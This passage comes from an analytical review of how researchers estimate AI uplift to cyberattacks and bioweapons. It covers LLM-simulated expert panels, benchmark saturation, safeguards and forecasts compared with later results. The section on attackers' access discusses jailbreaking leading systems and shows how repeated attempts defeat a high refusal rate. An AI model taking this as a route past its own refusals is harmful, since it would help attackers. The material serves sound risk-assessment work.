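One was the simulated experts' stated opinion that current AI would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They granted that a state's hackers could limit such problems, but even slight reductions in several factors compound when the model multiplies them.

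The other cause was a statistical artifact. For many baselines SaferAI had used lopsided ranges, with a small possibility of very high values. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which can lower the average even if the best guess goes up. In the earlier example, the most likely number of gangs was 20, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 60, and the average was 25. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 21, with a range of 16 to 26, the average falls by 16% to 21, although the expert predicted an increase. The same fall in all four main factors would cut expected damage by half.

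All four factors fell in the espionage scenario. Similar effects lowered individual factors in the scenarios on data theft, stolen passwords and attacks that knock services offline, but increases in other factors outweighed those decreases. The problem therefore probably distorts more results than the two that look odd. Modelers could avoid it by asking how many times larger AI would make a factor and multiplying the whole baseline range by the answer.

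The width of the simulated experts' ranges also did not reflect how much was known. The human panel became less certain as the hypothetical AI moved further beyond existing systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern, although they were most certain about current AI.

### A Delphi study without people

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) examined the method more systematically. It first appeared in February 2026 and is not entirely independent of SaferAI, because Fritz also co-wrote the nine-scenario report. The study used a language model for every role in a Delphi study: five experts, ranging from a malware analyst to a compliance officer, and a mediator that summarised their answers anonymously between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz ran the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

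Since nobody can observe the true values, the researchers looked for failures that would rule the method out. In one test, they removed a score from a table of AI systems' benchmark results and had the simulated experts predict it. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.95. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers hid what the AI systems and the benchmark were, and above 0.85 when they supplied this information, so the estimates responded to evidence. However, filling a gap in a table of scores is much easier than working out what a score means for crime, the question that had divided the pilot's participants.

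Lorenz and Fritz tested that harder inference by giving their simulated experts the pilot's questions. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points.

Nine people attended the pilot behind this comparison, and seven stayed to the end. The published table excludes the two who had misunderstood the question, so it also lists seven people, but not the same seven. Two of the people in the table gave no estimates for the third and fourth puzzles, presumably because they had left, so the "two human panels" for those puzzles consist of three people and two people.

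The 5.0 points are also only GPT-5.1's distance from group A. Group A was 16.6 points from group B, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from group B. Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from group A and mostly above it, so it was even further from group B. Both AI systems were therefore closer to group A than to group B, but the disagreement between the two groups is unresolved.

An expanded version of the study adds the nine specialists from SaferAI's ransomware project. Here the two AI systems' estimates differed from each other. The table shows the median estimates for criminals with an AI that saturates the benchmarks.

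| | Baseline without AI | Human specialists | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough figure of 12,000 attacks a year for the human specialists, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would raise the estimated number of attacks almost 19-fold. Both systems' answers included similar reasons for expecting some limit, such as law enforcement and a shortage of profitable victims, but the limits themselves were very different. Simulated experts are evidently not always cautious, although SaferAI's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 might suggest that they are.

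Varying the personas mattered much less. In the first round, different personas on the same AI system differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different systems differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between systems was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that disagreement between AI systems is a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within one panel. SaferAI's five simulated experts all ran on one system, so their agreement is weak evidence that uncertainty is low.

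The ransom payment estimates are the clearest case of simulated experts becoming less accurate as they came to agree. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. SaferAI wanted an estimate of the average payment when criminals have AI, and the human specialists understood this. But the wording was ambiguous, and on each AI system four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. On Opus 4.1, the one simulated expert that had read the question as intended started from $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after a summary showed it was an outlier.

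That misreading makes the starting figure 70% too low. The largest gap SaferAI reported between simulated and human estimates of quantities was also 70%, but this may be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different AI system and its own prompts.

Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the AI systems' recorded reasoning. After they clarified the question and ran it again, every simulated expert's first estimate for the least capable AI came within 6% of $550,000. The speed and low cost of such corrections are the best argument for the method. Running all the ransomware questions on GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, while reconvening nine specialists to correct one ambiguous sentence would take weeks. But the researchers knew to look for a mistake because a human panel had given a different answer, and SaferAI's other eight scenarios have no human panel.

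The method's estimates also differed from those of specialists outside cybersecurity. Both AI systems' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 from melting ice sheets under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

### Ratings below those of specialists

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (May 2026) studied a simpler question about cyber risk, with more people, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*. They described an invented technology company's answers to 18 questions about its security, such as whether it kept an inventory of its software. Fifty people who worked in security or information technology and five language models rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10.

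The people gave an average rating of 3.60, and the language models gave 1.94. The 32 senior and specialist staff gave an average of 3.87, so the gap was wider for the most experienced. The language models' average ratings still had a correlation of about 0.81 with the human averages. A correlation can be high even if every rating in one set is half the matching rating in the other, so the study gives more support to using language models to rank risks than to measure them.

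The language models rated the risk lower than people did, and Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimated it. But the company was imaginary, so there was no record of break-ins to check the ratings against, and the people disagreed widely among themselves. Most of the company's answers were reassuring, and experienced staff may have discounted them because they had heard such claims before. That would be a good reason to trust the staff, but their ratings alone don't show that this is what happened. The five language models also differed from one another. ChatGPT 5 averaged 2.92, close to the 3.12 of the less senior staff, and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 1.50.

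The study shows that language models and specialists can read the same description and use a risk scale differently, which is a reason for caution when putting either group's numbers into a formula. The study also did not concern uplift.

### AI estimating the risk from AI

Another objection is that using AI to estimate AI risk is circular. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate uplift in eight scenarios, and used the same model's Cybench results to define the best AI of autumn 2025. For the risk factors linked to Cybench, SaferAI was in effect asking the model how much criminals would gain from a system as good at hacking as itself. Language models also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, although a human specialist checked part of the ranking. A systematic mistake about what makes hacking difficult could therefore enter the calculation twice.

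Agreement between simulated and human experts is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including the kind of reports that security specialists read. If those reports exaggerate or neglect a danger, simulated and human experts may repeat the same error.

In SaferAI's mainly practical reply, Murray and colleagues argue that a simulated expert only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper. They also expect its forecasts to improve as AI becomes more capable in general. They call the method experimental and want it tested on questions with known answers. They also had a specialist check for implausible values. Lorenz and Fritz likewise present their own tests as only partial validation.

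The circularity is harmless if an outside check can expose mistakes, as the human panel did with the ransom question. For uplift, though, the outside check is mostly other people's untested estimates. If the simulated experts matched the human ones, they could replace them at lower cost, but the match wouldn't show that either panel was accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) took the idea much further, introducing a public dashboard on which four leading AI systems forecast catastrophes, including ones that AI itself might cause. The institute picks the systems by their scores on an index of AI capability, then has them predict that index and estimate how the risk depends on it. In September 2026 the AI systems' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2%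 from human experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier. These systems gave a higher figure than the experts, unlike those in Pinto and colleagues' study, so no simple correction for optimism would fix both sets of forecasts.

The institute trusts such forecasts mainly because an AI system matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. This result answers the circularity objection better than agreement with a panel does, because real events determine the score. The evidence is strongest for questions that resolve soon and often. The four systems' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and a good score on ordinary events can't show which end of that range is closer to the truth.

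## Scenarios, defences and safeguards the models leave out

Forecasters can estimate only the harms that modellers ask about, so better forecasters would not fill every gap in a risk model. SaferAI asked about nine kinds of cyberattack, and assumed that victims keep their existing defences and that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities. Some of these choices make the estimates too low and others too high.

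### Nine scenarios out of many

Murray and colleagues chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack method. They favoured combinations that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, near-duplicates, and any in which they expected AI to make little difference. They often had to narrow a scenario further to keep it accurate. The ransomware model for smaller companies, for example, covers only about 10 of an estimated 200 gangs. Its baseline is about $102 million a year, while they cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars for all cybercrime.

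The nine models also count only economic damage, although an attack on a power network can kill people. Halstead and Righetti note that criminals and states could use elite exploits for espionage, a harm they did not estimate. These omissions all make the estimated total too low.

SaferAI's formula is also hard to apply to attacks that nobody makes today. If AI enabled amateur hackers to sabotage a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers would be zero, and multiplying it by any uplift would still give zero. Modelers would instead have to choose absolute numbers of attackers and attempts, with no past attacks to base them on. SaferAI studies a milder version of this change by pairing scenarios, such as ransomware against small and against large companies, to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended targets. Murray and colleagues think modelers would need a different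 method altogether for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined.

The models can also miss harm that spans two scenarios. In one of the nine, criminals steal passwords and sell them to other criminals, who do most of the damage later. Murray and colleagues modeled the theft in detail but estimated the later damage only roughly, and considered only buyers who use the passwords for ransomware. They suggest linking this model to others, such as the ransomware model. Each link would need its own estimates. For example, four kinds of buyer, each with a share of the passwords, a success rate and a damage figure, would add 12 estimates, or 60 across the five levels of AI ability.

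### When a partial estimate is a lower bound

Jackson and colleagues treat many current risk models as lower bounds because the models don't cover every scenario. Damage can't be negative, so the true total for nine scenarios can't exceed the true total for all possible scenarios. The field has no agreed test of how many scenarios are enough, and coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards.

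The argument fails if the estimates for the nine scenarios are themselves too high. Suppose those scenarios account for 60% of all damage from cybercrime. A model that overstates their damage by half will give 90% of the true total, which is still a lower bound, but one that doubles their damage will give 120%. The result stays below the truth only while

*share of the harm covered × factor by which the model overstates it < 1*

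Nobody knows either number for SaferAI's models.

The case for treating the uplift estimates as a lower bound is weaker still. AI may reduce some kinds of crime by helping defenders, so uplift in the omitted scenarios could be negative. SaferAI also deliberately left out attacks in which it expected little uplift. If the modeled attacks cause $1 billion of damage a year and AI doubles it, while all other attacks cause $4 billion and AI doesn't affect them, damage rises by 100% in the model but by only 20% overall. SaferAI recommends using its relative figures rather than its totals, but its choice of scenarios probably makes the relative figures too high for cybercrime in general.

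### Attackers and defenders who react

SaferAI's models describe a typical attack on victims whose defences never change. The critic who preferred direct estimates of total harm listed several reactions that such a model leaves out. Some would raise the estimate and others would lower it.

Profitable attacks attract more attackers, which makes a static estimate too low, although specialists may already have allowed for some of them when SaferAI asked how many gangs there would be with AI. Easy targets also run out, which makes a static estimate too high. Suppose criminals succeed against 6% of the 1,000 least protected companies and 2% of the rest. If they attack the weakest 1,000 first, they break into 60. A static model predicts 120 break-ins from 2,000 attacks, but the second 1,000 attacks add only 20, for a total of 80.

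Defenders can use AI too, for example to find and fix software flaws before criminals discover them. Murray and colleagues left this out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That is a good reason to trust a static estimate for a few months, but SaferAI's figures cover a whole year.

Halstead and Righetti worked out a rough timetable for how AI would affect the risk from computer worms. AI can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, but it does less to speed up installing the patches. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that users now install 90% of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months, and they expect a newly released AI system to raise the risk before patches are installed. They expect defenders to begin to benefit after about 6 to 12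 months, as software checked with AI by its developers replaces older versions. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous.

A yearly estimate has to average over these phases. Suppose worms normally cause $1 billion of damage a year. After a new AI system comes out, the rate of damage doubles for three months, then falls to half its normal level for the rest of the year. Damage for the year is $875 million, less than if nobody had released the system. A model that extrapolated the first three months to the whole year would give $2 billion.

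Past attacks have also led people to improve their defences. Lone hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made this much harder. But defenders can make things worse for a while if they use AI to find thousands of flaws and publish more patches than users can install, because attackers may use the patches to locate flaws that users haven't yet fixed.

Phishing shows how much a single defence can change an estimate. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of the messages that an automated AI system had prepared, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of phishing messages and never flagged a genuine one. If every mailbox had a filter that good, people would click on only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages. If half of mailboxes had one, they would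 click on about 28%. These figures don't account for criminals testing their messages against the filter and rewriting those it caught, as they would.

### What it costs to model the reactions

The Berkeley network can include defences, and its designers suggest using evidence such as how quickly victims contain an attack and how often organisations retrain their filters. Adding defences is difficult because a Bayesian network needs a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that influence an outcome. If the volume of phishing depends on two variables with three possible states each, experts must supply nine sets. A third three-state variable raises the number to 27, and a fourth to 81.

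A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't represent attackers and defenders continually responding to each other. Modelers can work around this by giving each variable a separate copy for every month, but they must then estimate how each month depends on the one before. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modeling as another option, which simulates many individual attackers and defenders following rules that the modelers must supply.

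A less demanding option is to keep the models static and rebuild them often. They would need rebuilding anyway, because criminals change their methods. The Clop ransomware gang, for instance, was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. Workshop participants generally thought that models should be updated after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new attack campaign, and not only on a schedule. Building one SaferAI model takes up to a month of part-time work, so a single team redoing all nine from scratch could need nine months, by which time it might have to start again. The participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

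### The 2008 review of bioterrorism estimates

The closest precedent for modeling deliberate attackers is the US government's attempt to calculate the risk of bioterrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that used event trees, like those in the WASH-1400 reactor study, to rank 28 biological agents by risk. Experts gave a probability for each choice a terrorist would make, such as the target and the pathogen, and computer models estimated the casualties. DHS asked the National Research Council to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), described mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and a more basic problem with the way DHS had represented terrorists.

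Five of the reviewers explained this last objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that DHS had treated a terrorist's decision as an event with a fixed probability, like an earthquake or a reactor failure. An analyst who had assessed the attacks of September 2001 this way would have multiplied the small chance that al-Qaeda would pick the World Trade Center by the small chance that it would use planes, and would have concluded that the risk was insignificant. But terrorists pick the target and weapon that best serve their aims rather than choosing at random.

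This example is a little unfair to the method, because small probabilities spread over many possible targets can add up to a large total. Fixed probabilities are more misleading when a government uses them to choose its defences. Suppose terrorists are equally likely to attack either of two cities, and an attack on either would kill 1,000 people. The government then makes the first city impossible to attack. A model with fixed probabilities would lower its estimate of expected deaths from 1,000 to 500. But terrorists who notice the new defences will attack the second city and still kill 1,000 people.

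The probability of a terrorist's choice, the reviewers wrote, "should be an output of analysis, not an input", as DHS (2008) quoted them in a long rebuttal of their draft. They proposed three ways to calculate it:

- a decision model, in which both the terrorists and the government make choices, and chance governs only matters such as whether the terrorists succeed in acquiring a pathogen;
- a three-stage model, in which the government invests in visible defences, the terrorists respond to them, and the government deals with the attack using whatever it has bought;
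- a model from game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate one another, with random variation in the consequences.

The reviewers also said that nobody should base decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected it.

DHS answered that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It objected that the proposed models assumed terrorists always knew which attack would do the most damage, which the government's own simulations could not always predict. A realistic version would need data on how much damage terrorists expected to do, and no such data existed. DHS added that a simpler method it had run in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of its rankings, and that specialists disagreed about whether probabilistic models were suitable for terrorism.

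Even so, DHS accepted much of the advice. It had already adopted several recommendations in its 2008 assessment and budgeted for work on decision models the following year. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS publicly promised to use "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions.

An analyst can take a terrorist's intelligence into account, as DHS rightly said, but the estimate reflects the defences the analyst had in mind and does not change when somebody adds a new defence to the model. SaferAI's figures have the same weakness. If a user of the ransomware model lowers the chance that attackers gain higher privileges, to represent better controls, expected damage falls in proportion, even though real gangs might find another way in or move on to another victim.

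The reviewers' remedy may suit ransomware better than bioterrorism. Ransomware gangs mostly want money, which is easier to model than the mixed aims of a terrorist group. They also attack often enough to learn what pays, so it is more reasonable to assume they choose well.

### Attackers who can't get the AI

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a company's safeguards or by modifying a system that anyone can download. This makes the estimates too high wherever safeguards stop some attackers. Murray and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people could still jailbreak even the leading systems. They suggest that, as safeguards improve, modellers should also multiply the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

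That factor should apply only to the damage AI adds, because criminals can still attack without AI. In the invented example of the 20 gangs, damage was $10 million a year without AI and $32.4 million with it. If safeguards kept out three-quarters of the criminals, AI would add roughly $5.6 million instead of $22.4 million, for a total of $15.6 million. An estimate that assumed full access would be about twice the actual damage in the modeled scenarios. It would be a lower bound on all harm only if those scenarios covered less than half of it.

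A single access factor would probably not be enough, because state hackers are more likely than amateurs to get past safeguards. SaferAI's five classes of attacker would each need their own, and these factors would change whenever a company improved its safeguards or somebody released a similar system for anyone to download. The Berkeley team suggests using the rate at which AI systems refuse harmful requests as evidence, but persistent attackers can overcome a high refusal rate. If a system refuses 95% of such requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the company bans them first.

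In the first wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked their panel how the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage would change under two alternatives to their default of open release without safeguards. Under one, companies keep the AI on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and protect it against jailbreaking and against theft by individual hackers. Under the other, the public gets the AI with these protections for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers use an unrestricted version. After that, anyone can download it.

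The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that both policies would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small reduction. The responses support the view that leaving out safeguards makes estimates too high, but they don't give modelers a reliable correction because only 21 people answered that wave.

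Respondents generally expected refusals to affect less skilled hackers most, including the lone hackers in the study's scenario. Many worried that more sophisticated attackers would steal the AI, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Companies would also find it hard to distinguish criminals from legitimate researchers. Refusals can stop defenders as well as attackers, so a factor that only reduces attackers' access would miss part of the effect.

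Participants often thought that four months of early access might be too short, because defenders would have many flaws to repair. Some argued that the later open release would cancel out the benefit. Halstead and Righetti's timetable partly supports these doubts, since they expect defenders to gain from AI-checked software only after 6 to 12 months. Anthropic tried a form of early access in 2026, when it initially limited Claude Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

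Experts in the biology survey by Williams and colleagues expected safeguards to reduce risk much more. In the median forecast, protection against jailbreaking and compulsory screening of DNA and RNA orders together cut the added risk from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points a year, a drop of nearly 90%. If safeguards against cyberattacks worked as well, an estimate that ignored them would greatly overstate the uplift.

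### Rare and extreme losses

A rare disaster can account for most of the average damage per attack and still be easy to overlook. Suppose 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $1 million each and the remaining one costs $2 billion. The true average is about $3 million, so a specialist who pictures a typical attack will estimate only a third of that. Murray and colleagues accept that people struggle to allow for such extremes intuitively, and that modeling them separately would probably give better estimates. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a certain amount.

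Past losses are a poor guide to how bad an attack could be. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. If NotPetya had cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, average yearly damage from such worms between 2009 and 2025 would have been about $6 billion instead of about $650 million.

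To model extreme losses separately, SaferAI would need to estimate at least two more numbers for each scenario, the chance of an extreme loss and its size. Across nine scenarios and five levels of AI ability, that means at least 90 more estimates, all about events with little or no precedent. These estimates could also be too high, as in the worm survey, where one tiny probability of a trillion-dollar loss added billions to the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem by asking how likely a worm is to cause at least $10 billion of damage, but the answer is the same whether the worst worm would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion.

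## Forecasts of AI capability and uplift compared with later results

A worm that causes $10 billion of damage is so rare that checking a forecast of one could take decades. Researchers can check other parts of the risk models much sooner, such as forecasts of when AI would reach particular abilities and how much it would then help people. They can already compare some of these forecasts with results.

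### When AI could write elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti asked their panel when a study would find that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write elite exploits within three months, the condition on which their damage estimates are based. To count as elite, an exploit must work without the victim even visiting a web page, run the attacker's code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and work against more than 10 million systems.

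The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029 (2032 and 2030 in the first wave of the survey alone). The panel answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when AI was good at finding software flaws but poor at writing code to exploit them. Even in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts costing about $4,000. Both worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed. Given the same flaws, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. It also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

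Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative, but they don't think AI has met the condition, mainly because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos to the public without strong cyber safeguards. That concerns who can use the AI, whereas the condition is about what hackers could do if they had it. A company could run the study on a system it had never released.

Their other reasons are more relevant to the condition. Expert teams with very large computing budgets, not moderately skilled hackers, obtained Anthropic's results, and no single exploit had all four features. The closest was an attack on a file-sharing service in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on only a small fraction of servers. Separately, *ExploitBench* (2026) measures how far AI can get with 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and Edge. By May 2026, Mythos Preview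 had achieved full code execution with 21 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 2.

| Exploit | No action by victim | Runs code remotely | High privileges | Over 10 million systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windows, starting from a limited account | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| V8, inside the browser | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Attackers often chain exploits. Combining a browser exploit with a Windows exploit might provide the missing privileges, but the victim would still have to open a web page.

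In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had continued, AI would have reached the same level around the end of 2026, still years before the panel's dates. This makes it less convincing to excuse the forecasters on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen Mythos. However, Mythos may fall short of the panel's condition, in which case the comparison is weaker evidence against the forecasts.

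Specialists in measuring AI progress also underestimated it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and newer systems then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over two years, the first rate implies an eightfold increase and the second about 34-fold. AISI calculated that leaving out any one AI system moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single system explains the revision.

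The evidence is more mixed on finding flaws, which a hacker has to do before exploiting them. The organisations that used Mythos Preview reported a surge in the number of serious flaws they found in their software, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the surge came from the better AI and how much from the extra spending. In curl, a widely used program that earlier AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

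Access was still restricted in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one system, one of them for general use with safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks. A publicly downloadable AI without safeguards would probably have to come from another developer, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest downloadable systems. The Chinese system Kimi K3 scored 75% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) in November, five points behind the leader. But that benchmark tests finding and patching bugs, not writing exploits, where Mythos made its clearest advance.

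Only a trial with real hackers would settle the matter. A trial with 40 participants working for three months each would take ten person-years of skilled labour, not counting any comparison group. If ten participants succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would still run from about 14% to 40%, and those ten people would have exploits for widely used software.

### When AI would match expert virologists

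One condition in the biology survey was much easier to check. Williams and colleagues asked their experts and forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

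Most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted that AI would not match a top team of human virologists on a virology troubleshooting test until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than most participants had predicted.

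Under this same condition, the median expert had raised their estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%, so a literal reading of the survey now gives 1.5%. But people who are asked to suppose something they consider unlikely may change their other assumptions to fit it. An expert who expected this result in the 2030s might have imagined AI that was far more advanced in every respect, including at guiding a beginner through lab work, whereas the AI that achieved it was very good at answering virology questions.

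A later survey suggests that the higher estimate did not last. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the institute had published the o3 result. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two panels differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. However, the earlier panel's estimate rose fivefold when it was asked to assume this capability, while the later median showed no visible increase after the capability had been demonstrated.

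### Benchmarks that AI has outgrown

SaferAI's cyber models contain no dates, but they include an estimate for AI that saturates both Cybench and BountyBench. Once such AI exists, the estimate applies to the present, and researchers can test it.

AI had saturated Cybench by April 2026, about six months after Murray and colleagues ran their simulations. In those simulations, run in October 2025, they took Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best available system, with 55% of the tasks solved. *Section 3*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, lists first-attempt scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the 35 of 40 tasks that Anthropic ran. Sources differ on which system saturated the benchmark first. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% when allowed 30 attempts at each task, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry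 body, credits Mythos with being the first to complete every task.

There is less evidence for BountyBench. The original study, *BountyBench* (2025), reported that the best system found 12.5% of the flaws without a hint about where to look, and SaferAI used this score. The same system repaired 90% of flaws in the patching tasks. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database lists results for ten systems, the same number as the original study tested. Systems that can exploit browsers would probably do far better now, but that is a guess. SaferAI's top level assumes an AI that can solve the hardest BountyBench task the team selected.

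SaferAI's networks take the Cybench and BountyBench scores separately, so a user could still make a partial update by entering the highest level for Cybench and trying several levels for BountyBench. This would give a range of damage estimates for today's AI. Comparing that range with actual losses would also require adjusting for safeguards, which the estimates leave out.

Benchmark saturation is another problem for the test. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score about 100% on Cybench, so every risk factor linked to it gets the same value for either system, even though Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The specialists estimated what criminals could do with an AI that had just reached the top of the benchmark, and the newest systems may be far more capable than that. If losses exceeded SaferAI's estimate, the specialists might have been wrong,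 or the AI might have been better than the one they had in mind.

Several groups are building harder benchmarks that could replace the current ones. But Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, tests designed to last for years now saturate within months. The specialists would also have to make new estimates for each replacement.

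### Novices in a laboratory

Benchmarks test what AI can do, but measuring uplift requires a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out how to do each task and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the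 results did not know who had used AI.

The tasks were modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five people without it.

Before anyone knew the trial's results, Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the success rates. The trial's planners had also made their own assumptions to decide how many people to recruit.

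| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

*Forecasts are medians. The ratios for forecasts are ratios of those medians.*

The forecast for people with AI was clearly too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and chance can't plausibly explain why only 4 did. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts' median, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off.

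The forecasts of relative uplift are much harder to reject, and risk models depend heavily on relative uplift. With only nine successes, the 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a reduction in success, no effect, and the doubling that superforecasters expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The virologists' forecasts also look better on this measure, since their medians imply the smallest relative uplift of any group in the table.

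Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence of modest uplift, though they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

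Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). Four benchmarks allowed a comparison with experts who had only the internet, and novices with AI did better on three of them. Laboratory participants used many of the same AI systems.

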